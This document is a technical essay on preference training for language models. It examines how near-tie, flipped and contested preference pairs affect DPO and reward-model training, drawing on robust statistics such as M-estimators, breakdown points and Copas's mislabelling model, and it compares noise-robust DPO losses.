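# Should preference training discount the pairs that humans barely distinguish?

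## How preference training uses pairs, and what makes a pair doubtful

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers steer it towards answers that people prefer. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Developers rely on comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Many of these choices are close calls, and some are mistakes. To keep errors out of the model, developers and researchers often discount doubtful pairs, either by giving them less weight in training or by removing them. But the worry is that close calls carry finer distinctions of value that a model cannot learn from easy cases.

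### Where the pairs come from

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA collected about 40,000 pairs. The team took real user prompts from two public archives of chatbot conversations, generated two answers to each with different models from a pool of 17, and had three to five annotators compare them. Each annotator graded one answer as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and wrote a short justification. The grades run from −3 to +3 without a zero, so annotators could not declare a tie. For each pair, the team kept the three grades closest together, discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. Pairs that came out at zero stay in the published data, but the team did not train on them.

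Developers discard much of the detail about how strongly annotators preferred a response before training starts. For Meta's Llama 3, annotators graded their preferences on four levels, and the developers kept only the top two, "significantly better" and "better", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic left the weakest preferences out of its 2022 dialogue dataset and treated all the others as equal. In the simulation framework *AlpacaFarm* (2023), about 18% of the labels were "slightly better", and the developers trained on them like any other label.

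Close pairs also become more common as models improve, so a rule that drops them discards more data with each generation. For Llama 2, Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 batches. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share graded "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply from early batches to late ones, because annotators were choosing between two answers of equally high quality.

### From a choice to a push on the model

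Nearly all of the methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how people choose. It gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the gap between the answers. Three gaps show how it behaves:

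| Gap | Chance that a person picks the better answer | Chance that two independent judgments agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the middle one, counting two judgments as agreeing if both favour the better answer or both favour the worse. At a gap of 0.2, 45 of every 100 labels favour the slightly worse answer, which can happen without any of those 45 people making a mistake.

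A small retest suggests where real grades fall on this scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side in 17 of 29 cases they had first graded "slightly better" (58.6%) and in 34 of 46 graded "much better" (73.9%). If the two judgments were independent, the Bradley-Terry model would turn those rates into gaps of about 0.9 and 1.7. The samples are too small for firm estimates. The lower rate is compatible with random choice but also with a gap well above 1, so "slightly better" need not mean "no real difference". The researchers still dropped the slight preferences from their model.

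Developers can use the pairs in two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, a separate network that scores single answers. Training reduces the loss −log σ(r(W) − r(L)), where r(W) is the score of the labelled winner and r(L) is the score of the loser. This raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

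Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning here: high reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a reference, which is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. They write π for the probabilities that the model in training (the "policy") gives to answers; call those of the reference π₀. The best possible policy for a reward r is then

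π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z a constant for each prompt. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. In the difference between two answers to the same prompt Z cancels, and what remains is the margin:

m = β [log(π(W)/π₀(W)) − log(π(L)/π₀(L))].

The margin, m, measures how much more strongly the model favours the labelled winner than it did before preference training. It is negative when the model favours the winner less than it did then. Putting m into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, −log σ(m).

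How hard does one pair push? The slope of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the slope of −log σ(m) is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). By the chain rule, each pair moves the model in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(W) − ∇log π(L)].

The bracket raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The factor σ(−m) is the pair weight, which is 0.5 at a margin of zero, about 0.05 at a margin of 3, and about 0.95 at −3. DPO thus gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the language model degenerate. However, the weighting also gives a mislabeled easy pair as much weight as a correctly labeled pair that the model has yet to learn.

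This formula does not include the grade. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that ordinary DPO uses only the direction of a preference, not its strength.

### Near-ties, flipped labels and contested pairs

Researchers often file all doubtful pairs under "noise". At least three different things go by that name.

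In a near-tie the gap is close to zero, and people choose either answer about equally often. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. A user proposes a game of taking turns to continue a story and asks whether the model is ready. One answer is "Sounds fun! I'm ready. Give me your first sentence." The other is "I'm ready! Let's do it. Give me your first sentence!" The dataset marks the first as the winner, but neither label would seem to be a mistake.

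A flipped label favours the answer that the annotator would reject on careful reflection. In another pair from the same dataset, the prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called, based on a film's plot summary, and instructs the model to reply "No answer" if the summary does not settle the question. The summary does not settle it, and one answer says so, while the other is "Impis". The labeller, a reward model, scored "Impis" higher. The gap between the two answers is large, but the label favours the wrong one.

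In a contested pair, annotators hold firm and opposite preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects many such pairs from datasets with several annotators per pair. In one, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. In another, the question is about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects physical discipline, and the other lists methods. In 11% of the pairs in one dataset and 15% in another, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. No single gap describes such a pair. If half the annotators have a gap of +3 and half a gap of −3, the votes split evenly, just as they would on a near-tie.

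Asking the same people again would distinguish a true near-tie from a contested pair. Each person would repeat their earlier choice about half the time on a near-tie, but about 91% of the time on the contested pair just described. Few preference datasets include such a retest.

These categories are not always distinct. The definition of a flipped label assumes that the annotator has a settled view, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that this always holds. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions even though they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. A label produced this way is neither right nor wrong about the annotator's values.

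### Four measures that do not agree

Nobody observes the gap directly, so researchers looking for doubtful pairs use a proxy: the annotators' votes, the rating gap (the difference between the two answers' scores from raters or a judge model), the margin of a model in training, or the similarity of the two texts.

Votes are the most direct evidence of what people want, but even before considering contested pairs, the votes alone cannot show whether a near-even split comes from a small difference between the responses or from a vague prompt. Khorasani and colleagues use a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise level, and the chance of a choice depends on the gap between the two responses' scores divided by that level. A gap of 1 on a vague prompt with five times the usual noise then produces the same 55% majority as a gap of 0.2 on a clear one.

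Cleaning up the votes can also hide disagreement. Suppose three annotators grade a pair +2 and two grade it −2. The HelpSteer3 rule keeps the three grades that lie closest together, which here are the three +2s, so the pair enters the dataset as an undisputed "better".

The distribution of grades varies both within and between datasets. In the HelpSteer3 subsets that one contractor managed, most grades are near "better" for one response or the other, while grades in the multilingual subset, which came from another contractor, peak around zero. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA suspect that the contractors trained their annotators differently, though easier prompts might also explain the difference. By Khorasani and colleagues' counts, taking out the ties removes about 6% of HelpSteer3's training pairs but 22% of those in its predecessor, HelpSteer2.

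A rating gap is easy to get, because a reward model can supply one for every pair, and there is some reason to trust it. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites work from 2022 which found that the accuracy of preference models roughly follows the logistic function of the difference in their scores, across a hundredfold range of model sizes. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) averaged the score differences of ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data and checked the labels against GPT-4, then a leading model. GPT-4 agreed with the label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the average most strongly favored the response labeled better, 54.4% where the average was near zero, and 16.4% where it most strongly favored the other response.

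That is good evidence about averages over hundreds of pairs, but not about single pairs, as the Zulu question shows. The reward model scored "Impis" 6.2 points above "No answer", while it scored the two replies to the game 0.7 points apart. A filter that drops pairs with small rating gaps would remove the game pair, which is a harmless near-tie, and keep the Zulu pair, whose label is flipped, as one of the clearest examples in the data. The model that Huang and colleagues meant to train did better on the Zulu question, since its own probabilities, averaged over the length of each answer, favoured "No answer" by 5.5.

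The margin is not a safer guide on its own. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation between margins and rating gaps on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of pairs with machine-made ratings. Some pairs with high margins had strongly negative rating gaps. Two language models of different sizes from the same family agreed closely on the margins, but that may only mean they make the same mistakes. Reward models also disagreed with each other. Pairs built to have the widest possible rating gap under one strong reward model often looked ambiguous under another of similar standing. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares individual pairs from Anthropic's data and gives similar reason to doubt that a pair's margin shows its quality.

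Reward models can also score one response clearly above the other when annotators see a tie or disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested a leading reward model on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On average, it gave the response it scored higher a 0.76 probability of winning, compared with 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. The reward models they tested also produced similar score differences whether annotators agreed or disagreed.

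*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts pairs by margin into clean, flipped and tied. When the method was run on the same human votes, its average tie score, on a scale from zero to one, was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divided pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The scores rise in the right order, but the differences are too small to help much with any single pair.

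Text similarity is the crudest proxy for how hard humans find it to choose between two responses. It does catch some near-ties, such as the pairs in *AlpacaFarm* that differed only in punctuation. Annotators there had instructions to grade marginal differences as "slightly better". But changing a single word can make a correct answer wrong, and very different texts can be equally good. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used pairs chosen for their substantial differences in content, yet participants judged 18% of them "about the same".

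The margin also cannot distinguish near-ties or flipped labels from clear cases when DPO starts. The policy is then a copy of the reference, so π(y)/π₀(y) equals 1 for every answer, every margin is zero, and all pairs carry the same weight of 0.5. Differences appear only as training proceeds, and the doubtful labels help to shape them. To get round this, Deng and colleagues first train a small model on a random sample of the pairs and take the margins from that model. Huang and colleagues drop the reference from the calculation. Cho and colleagues run ordinary DPO for a warm-up period before they correct anything. When they removed both the warm-up and a check on the confidence of each correction, their model's average win rate against one trained by plain DPO fell from 59% to 49%.

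### What can be done with a doubtful pair

The treatments in use differ in what they assume is wrong with the pair.

- Remove it, as Meta did with the two weaker grades for Llama 3.
- Down-weight it, by multiplying its loss by a factor below one.
- Smooth the label, by treating the marked answer as the winner with a probability of, say, 90%; training then settles at a margin of about 2.2 instead of pushing it up without limit.
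- Reverse the label, as Wang and colleagues at Fudan University did with the pairs that their ten reward models most opposed.
- Model ties as an outcome of their own, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, do with two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, so that a pair marked as a tie pulls the margin towards zero.
- Scale the required margin to the grade, as Khorasani and colleagues do, so that the model must favour a "much better" answer by more than a "slightly better" one.

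Scaling the margin is a mild form of discounting. In its simplest form, the loss becomes −log σ(m − k), with k = 1 for "slightly better" and k = 3 for "much better", and the pair weight is σ(k − m). At the start of training, the slight preference has a weight of 0.73 and the strong one 0.95, while ordinary DPO gives both 0.5. The weight of the slight preference also falls sooner as the margin m grows.

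Whether preference training should discount such pairs depends partly on how much bad labels can distort a model and whether discounting limits the damage. Statistical tools for studying this robustness include the influence function, which measures how far a small amount of bad data moves an estimate, and the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. The answer also depends on whether the discounted pairs hold information about what people care about. If they do, a model trained without them may be more robust to bad labels but capture people's values less precisely.

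A remedy for flipped labels does not carry over to near-ties. Take a pair with a gap of 0.2 and a model whose margin is zero. Of 100 labels, 55 push towards the slightly better answer with weight 0.5, and 45 push the other way with the same weight. The average push per label is 0.05 towards the better answer. It falls to zero when the margin reaches 0.2, because σ(0.2) is 0.55, the share of labels that favour that answer. Labels that look like noise individually therefore combine to train the model to prefer the better answer only slightly. A flipped label on a clear pair pushes in the wrong direction, with a weight that starts at 0.5 and grows as the model learns from the rest of the data. Removing it only helps, provided that one can find it.

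However, most prompts in such datasets come with only one pair of answers, and standard training uses one label per pair. The 55 and the 45 therefore have to come from different pairs, and they average out only if the model treats those pairs as alike. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

A contested pair differs from both a near-tie and a flipped label because annotators have strong, opposing preferences. If half rate the pair +3 and half rate it −3, their labels push the model's margin in opposite directions and balance at zero. The model then learns to score the two responses equally, though no annotator considers them equal. Dropping the pair doesn't record the disagreement either. A filter on split votes catches both contested pairs and near-ties, but it can miss a flipped label if several annotators made the same mistake.

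## What robust statistics says about rejecting data

Robust statistics studies how estimates behave when some data are wrong or the assumed model is only roughly right. Most arguments for discounting doubtful pairs use its terms, and several newer preference losses use its formulas. But its founders worked mainly with continuous measurements, where a bad value can lie far from all the good ones. A preference label has only two possible values, so not all of their results apply to it.

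### Contamination and M-estimators

In 1960 John Tukey showed that slight contamination can erase the advantage of a standard statistical method. On perfectly normal data, the standard deviation is about 12% more efficient as a measure of spread than the average absolute deviation. If two readings in a thousand come from a distribution three times as wide, that advantage disappears. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, calls this finding Tukey's most decisive contribution to the field. Tukey worried most about contamination too slight to notice, because people would catch gross contamination anyway.

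Peter Huber turned the observation into a theory in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted in 1992). He assumed that readings come from a mixture,

F = (1 − ε)G + εH,

where G is a normal distribution, H is an unknown symmetric one and ε is the contamination rate. For each estimator he considered the worst possible H, and he then looked for the estimator whose variance in that worst case was smallest. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid.

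Huber's solution is one of a family he named M-estimators, short for "maximum-likelihood type". An M-estimator is the value T that minimises Σρ(xᵢ − T), where ρ penalises the distance between a reading and the estimate. Equivalently, T solves Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, where ψ is the slope of ρ. Each reading pulls on the estimate by ψ(xᵢ − T), and at the solution the pulls cancel.

Take six readings of the same quantity: 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 50. Four common estimators treat the last one very differently.

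| Estimator | Pull ψ(u) of a reading at distance u | Estimate without the 50 | Estimate with the 50 | Efficiency on normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | u | 10.00 | 16.67 | 100% |
| Median | +1 or −1, by side | 10.00 | 10.05 | 64% |
| Huber's estimator | u, capped at ±k | 10.00 | 10.06 | 95% |
| Tukey's biweight | u(1 − (u/c)²)² up to distance c, then 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 95% |

Huber's estimator and the biweight need a unit of distance. A common choice is the median distance of the readings from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation on normal data. Here the median distance is 0.15, so the unit is 0.22. With the usual k = 1.345, Huber's estimator caps every pull at 0.30. The five good readings sum to 50, so the estimate T solves 50 − 5T + 0.30 = 0, which gives T = 10.06. The biweight's usual constant is c = 4.685, which puts its cutoff at a distance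 of 1.04. The reading of 50 is far beyond that cutoff and has no pull, so the other five give an estimate of 10.

### Influence and breakdown

Frank Hampel supplied two ways to compare such estimators in his doctoral work of 1968 and the papers that followed. The influence function measures what a tiny amount of contamination at a point x does to an estimate:

IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε,

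where δₓ is a distribution with all its probability at x. For an M-estimator with a fixed unit of distance, the influence function is ψ divided by a constant, so the table above already shows its shape for all four.

Huber recounts that Tukey later proposed a version for actual samples, called the sensitivity curve. To compute it, add a single reading x to n − 1 others and multiply the change in the estimate by n. Adding the 50 to the five good readings moves their mean by 6.67, and six times that is 40, the distance between the new reading and the old mean. A reading of 5,000 would give 4,990. For the median, the result is 0.3 in both cases. For the biweight, it is zero in both because the biweight's influence function falls back to zero, which is why statisticians call it redescending.

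The DPO loss behaves more like Huber's estimator because, as the margin turns against the label, the pair's weight levels off near 1 and never comes back down. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes a redescending alternative called Hölder-DPO.

An influence function covers only tiny amounts of contamination. For larger amounts, Hampel introduced the breakdown point, and David Donoho and Huber gave it a simple form for finite samples in 1983. In their version, an adversary adds m readings of any value to n good ones. The breakdown point is the smallest share of added readings, m/(n + m), that lets the adversary push the estimate beyond any limit. With the five good readings above, one addition is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/6. The median survives four additions, because the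 middle reading of the nine is still a good one. With a fifth, the median becomes the midpoint between a good reading and a bad one, so its breakdown point is 5/10.

Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that every M-estimator has a breakdown point of one half if its penalty ρ is symmetric and its pull is bounded and never decreases with distance. Redescending estimators also reach one half if ρ grows without limit. The biweight's ρ levels off, so its breakdown point depends on how the good readings are spread and is usually a little below one half.

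No estimator that shifts along with its data can have a breakdown point above one half. Suppose five readings lie near 10 and five near 50. We can't tell from the readings alone which five are bad, so a method that guards against the group near 50 fails whenever the group near 10 is the bad one. A high breakdown point is therefore a guarantee for cases where most of the data are known to be good. Looking back in 2002, Huber thought that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point close to 50% was as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with one below 5%.

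### What redescending estimators cost

The biweight's protection makes it somewhat less precise on clean data. With c = 4.685, it needs about 5% more readings than the mean to reach the same accuracy, and a smaller c requires even more. A reading's pull peaks at a distance of about 0.45c, or 2.1 units of spread, and declines beyond that, even for valid readings. Tukey thought users need not care about differences in efficiency between 90% and 100%. Huber was more critical of the biweight. He thought its pull declines too steeply compared with Hampel's earlier designs, although he allowed that users might never notice.

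A more serious problem is that the equation for T can have several solutions. In the sample of six, 50 is also a solution for the biweight. At T = 50, the five good readings are 40 away, beyond the cutoff of 1.04, and the remaining reading equals the estimate, so none of them pulls T in either direction. The total penalty at 50 is about four times the penalty at 10, but an algorithm that improves its estimate in small steps can't get from 50 to 10. If it starts from the mean, 16.67, it can't move at all, because every reading is beyond the cutoff. Analysts therefore start from the median or another robust estimate.

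Preference losses can have the same difficulty. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every pair a reliability weight, from 1 for a trusted label to 0 for one that should be reversed, and estimates the weights together with the model. Reversing every label and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a model that follows the labels and one that reverses them all can fit equally well. The method separates the two only by penalizing low weights and by starting from a model trained with ordinary DPO. That starting point works if the labels are mostly right.

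The most important drawback for preference data arises when the readings form two groups. Suppose 80 readings lie within 0.2 of 10 and another 20 lie within 0.2 of 20. The median falls inside the larger group, and at least half of all readings lie within 0.4 of it, so the unit of distance is at most 0.6 and the biweight's cutoff is at most 2.8. The 20 readings near 20 lie well outside the cutoff, so they get a weight of zero. The estimate is therefore near 10, almost the same as it would be without the smaller group.

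That is the right answer if the 20 readings came from a broken instrument. If they came from a second population, such as a minority of annotators with different values, the procedure has classified real data as error. The mean doesn't describe the sample any better, because it lies near 12, where there are no readings. Any method that returns a single number will misdescribe such a sample. To learn whether the small group is an error, an analyst has to look at where its readings came from.

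### Rejection rules and the Antarctic ozone readings

Many analysts instead use a simple rule, such as dropping every reading more than three standard deviations from the mean and averaging the rest. This rule does not reject the 50 from the six readings, because the outlier raises the mean to 16.67 and the standard deviation to 16.33, which puts it only 2.04 standard deviations from the mean. No reading in a sample of size n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, so the rule can never reject anything from a sample of ten or fewer. The same reading lies 180 robust units from the median, where one unit is 0.22.

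Several outliers can also hide one another, which statisticians call masking. With a second reading of 50 in the sample, each of the two lies only 1.46 standard deviations from the mean. In the opposite failure, called swamping, an outlier causes good readings to be rejected. With only one 50 in the sample, a test of whether the two largest values are jointly too far from the rest would reject 10.2 along with 50. Both failures can happen in preference training when the model used to check the labels was trained on those same labels. The model may learn systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers, and the correct labels then look like outliers.

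Tukey recommended a less mechanical approach than a cutoff. According to Huber's summary, he advised analysts to routinely run both a classical and a robust method, and to think hard whenever the results differ enough to matter.

The discovery of the ozone hole is often told as a warning about automatically rejecting data. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that spring ozone above their station at Halley Bay, measured from the ground, had dropped by about 40% since the 1970s. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been passing over Antarctica since 1978. In the popular version of the story, its software discarded the low readings as impossible, so NASA missed the ozone hole until others had found it.

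The software in fact flagged the readings as suspect and did not delete them. It flagged values below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone in a column of air, because ground stations had hardly ever reported anything so low. According to a later account by Pawan Bhartia, who worked on the satellite data, the team noticed in mid-1984 that many of the October 1983 readings over Antarctica had been flagged. The team compared these readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported normal values of about 300 units. The station's figures turned out to be wrong, but until then they gave the team good reason to suspect the satellite. Bhartia presented the low readings at a conference in Prague in August 1985, three months after the British paper. Shigeru Chubachi had shown low spring values from Japan's Syowa station at a symposium in Greece in 1984,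 though with only one year of data.

So the faulty reference contributed more to the delay than the filter did. The flags even helped, because they clustered in one region and one season, while random instrument errors would have been scattered. The team could see the cluster only because the flagged readings were still on file. A developer who filters preference pairs could likewise keep the rejected pairs and check whether they share a topic, a language or a group of annotators.

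### When a yes-or-no label counts as an outlier

The reading of 50 is recognisable as an outlier before anyone fits a model. A preference label names one answer or the other, and both are ordinary values, so a label is surprising only when it contradicts a confident prediction. A label for the worse answer is surprising at a gap of 3, but it is not an outlier at a gap of 0.2, where 45% of labels favour the worse answer.

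A flipped label on a near-tie is therefore almost impossible to recognise. Suppose an analyst knows the true gap of every pair, and 10% of labels are flipped at random. In 100 labels at a gap of 0.2, about 90 are honest, and 40.5 of those favour the slightly worse answer through ordinary variation. Ten are flipped, and 5.5 of those favour the worse answer. Of the 46 labels that go against the better answer, only 12% are flipped. The same calculation gives very different results at larger gaps:

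| Gap | Chance that an honest label favours the worse answer | Share of labels for the worse answer that are flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 12% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 3 | 5% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% |

With this error rate, a label in favor of the worse answer is more likely to be honest than flipped if the gap is below about 2.2.

Removing such labels anyway would also distort the data. Trimming both tails of a sample of measurements can leave its centre unchanged, but trimming the labels that contradict a model always removes them from one side. At a gap of 0.2, it would delete about seven honest labels for every flipped one. The 54 remaining labels would all favour the same answer, so a pair that people can barely distinguish would look like a unanimous choice.

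Luo and colleagues prove a limit on what any method can recover from one label per pair. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible test, with full knowledge of the gap d, misclassifies a label with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

That is 45% at a gap of 0.2 and 5% at a gap of 3. Finding every flipped label in a set of n pairs requires gaps that grow roughly as log n. If some fixed share of the pairs has gaps below any constant, the chance of finding every flip falls to zero as the dataset grows. For 40,000 pairs, log n is 10.6, whereas the small retest described earlier suggested gaps of about 0.9 for "slightly better" and 1.7 for "much better". The theorem therefore implies that no algorithm can find every flip in ordinary preference data with one label per pair. That is a strict standard, and a filter might still be useful if it caught only the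 flips on very clear pairs. The limit applies only to single labels, so collecting several independent labels per pair would avoid it.

### How bad points flatten a logistic regression

Statisticians fit yes-or-no data with logistic regression, which uses the same mathematics as the Bradley-Terry model. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, explains that misclassified responses and extreme predictor values can both distort the standard estimate, maximum likelihood. The distortion is worst when both occur in the same data point.

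Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* that severe outliers drive the coefficients of a logistic regression towards zero. The outliers never make the coefficients go to infinity, which is the textbook form of breakdown.

For example, take a reward model with a single feature, in which the gap between two answers is b·x, where x is how much the first exceeds the second on that feature. Suppose the true b is 1 and there are 100 ordinary pairs. Now add one pair with x = 1,000 whose label favours the second answer. For any positive b, this pair alone contributes a loss of log(1 + exp(1,000b)), which is more than 1,000b. At b = 0, each of the 101 pairs contributes log 2, or 0.69, for a total of 70. Fitting minimises the total loss, so the fitted b cannot give a total above 70. That means 1,000b is at most 70 and b is at most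 0.07. For two answers one unit apart, the added pair lowers the model's predicted chance that people choose the better one from 73% to at most 52%.

The estimate also stays bounded as long as the ordinary labels overlap, meaning that no value of b predicts all of them. Their loss then grows without limit as b moves away from zero in either direction. Each added point raises the total loss at b = 0 by only 0.69, so a few added points cannot push the best fit outside a fixed range.

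A single wrong label on a pair that should have been obvious makes every pair in the dataset look like a near-tie. A wrong label on a pair with x = 0.2 cannot do this, because its pull on b is at most 0.2, compared with up to 1,000 for the extreme pair. In this simple model, a developer who wants to preserve subtle preferences has far more to gain from finding wrong labels on clear pairs than from removing close pairs.

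The example shows the direction of the damage but not its likely size in a language model, which is much more flexible than a line with one coefficient. A language model may memorise a bad pair and leave its other predictions almost unchanged, and its internal features rarely reach values a thousand times the usual size.

Croux and colleagues consider weighted maximum likelihood as a more robust alternative. The usual version gives less weight to points with extreme predictors, whatever their labels. This protects the estimate but also discounts correctly labeled extreme pairs, which are among the most informative data in a logistic regression.

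### Making mislabelling part of the model

Tukey regarded robustness as something a procedure achieves by weighting or trimming observations. George Box, who coined the term, disagreed. Huber recalls Box's view that one should leave the data alone and make the model itself robust. For yes-or-no data the British statistician John Copas took Box's side in a 1988 paper on binary regression with contaminated data. Copas assumed that each response has a small probability ε of being recorded as its opposite. In the notation of preference pairs,

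P(label favours A) = (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d),

where d is the gap between A and B. However large the gap, the probability of a label for the worse answer never falls below ε, so the model always allows for a slip.

Fitting this formula changes how hard a contradictory label pulls. Differentiating the negative logarithm of the probability gives a pair weight of

(1 − 2ε)σ(m)σ(−m) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)).

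With an error rate of 10%, the weights compare with those of ordinary DPO as follows:

| Margin m | Weight in ordinary DPO | Weight with a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

In Copas's model, the weight redescends even though the model has no cutoff and rejects no data. Close calls keep most of their weight, while labels that contradict a confident prediction lose theirs. An ordinary fit, by contrast, shrinks its estimates when labels are randomly flipped. With 10% of labels flipped, it would estimate a true gap of 3 as 1.8 and a true gap of 0.2 as 0.16.

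Copas also compared the approach with an earlier method that down-weights badly fitted observations, and found the earlier method considerably more biased in small samples than plain logistic regression. Raymond Carroll and Shane Pederson replied in 1993 that simple versions of the down-weighting method have little bias, and that Copas's corrected estimate does not converge to the true value even with unlimited data. In 1998 Jerry Hausman, Jason Abrevaya and Fiona Scott-Morton extended the error model by allowing different rates for the two kinds of mistake, and applied it to survey answers about changing jobs. In 2014 Julie Tibshirani and Christopher Manning dealt with annotation mistakes in language data by giving each observation its own error term, with a penalty that keeps most terms at zero.

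All these models must infer the error rate from the labels, mostly from pairs where the prediction is confident. If 10% of labels favour the answer the model rates lower even when the gap seems very large, the model treats those labels as slips. It would estimate the same 10% error rate if one annotator in ten sincerely preferred that answer, and it would then give that annotator's labels the least weight on the pairs where the majority is most sure.

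## What the mathematics of preference losses shows about wrong labels

Copas dealt with wrong labels by changing the probability model and leaving the data alone. Since 2023 researchers have made similar changes to the DPO loss. Some of these losses need only one extra line of code, and they differ from DPO mainly in the pair weight, the factor that sets how strongly a pair affects the model's update at a given margin. The formulas for these weights show how each loss treats flipped labels and near-ties, though few of the researchers discuss near-ties.

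### Five losses and their pair weights

The model in training assigns a label the probability s = σ(m), where m is the margin. This probability is above 0.5 when the model agrees with the label and below 0.5 when it disagrees. The DPO loss is −log s, and it weights each pair by 1 − s.

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO in a short note in 2023. It is the label smoothing described earlier, with an assumed flip rate of ε:

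loss = −(1 − ε) log s − ε log(1 − s).

The pair weight is (1 − ε)(1 − s) − εs, which simplifies to 1 − ε − s, or DPO's weight minus ε. It is zero at s = 1 − ε and negative above that, so training on a pair lowers the model's confidence when that confidence is too high.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the conservative DPO loss from the exact loss for a label flipped with probability ε, −log[(1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s)], which has the same form as Copas's model. Conservative DPO replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which gives an upper bound on the exact loss. The bound is simple, but it lacks the robustness of Copas's model, because a label that the model being trained strongly contradicts keeps nearly all of its weight.

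Chowdhury and colleagues then propose a different correction, called rDPO, which subtracts the reversed label where conservative DPO adds it:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log s + ε log(1 − s)] / (1 − 2ε).

The subtraction makes the loss unbiased. Let L be the DPO loss on the correct label and L′ the DPO loss on the reversed one. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε, and the rDPO loss is then [(1 − ε)L − εL′]/(1 − 2ε). The label is flipped with probability ε, and L and L′ then swap places in the formula. When we average the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, the L′ terms cancel and the coefficient of L is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The rDPO loss on noisy labels therefore equals, on average, the ordinary DPO loss on clean ones.

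The pair weight of rDPO is 1 − s + ε/(1 − 2ε), or DPO's weight plus a constant. At a flip rate of 10% the constant is 0.125. A single flipped label thus pushes the model the wrong way even harder than in DPO, and only the extra push from all the correct labels makes up for it. How well this works depends on the amount of data. For a policy that is log-linear in k parameters, and a reference model whose answers cover the feature space well, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error after n pairs is at most of the order of

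(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(k/n).

The first factor is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 at 30% and 5 at 40%. Because the error falls with the square root of n, keeping the same bound takes about 1.6, 6 and 25 times as many pairs as with clean labels.

The proof assumes that the flip rate is known and is the same for every pair. In practice, developers would have to tune the rate on held-out data. The paper counts both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise, but it models only flipped labels, not honest labels on pairs that are nearly equal.

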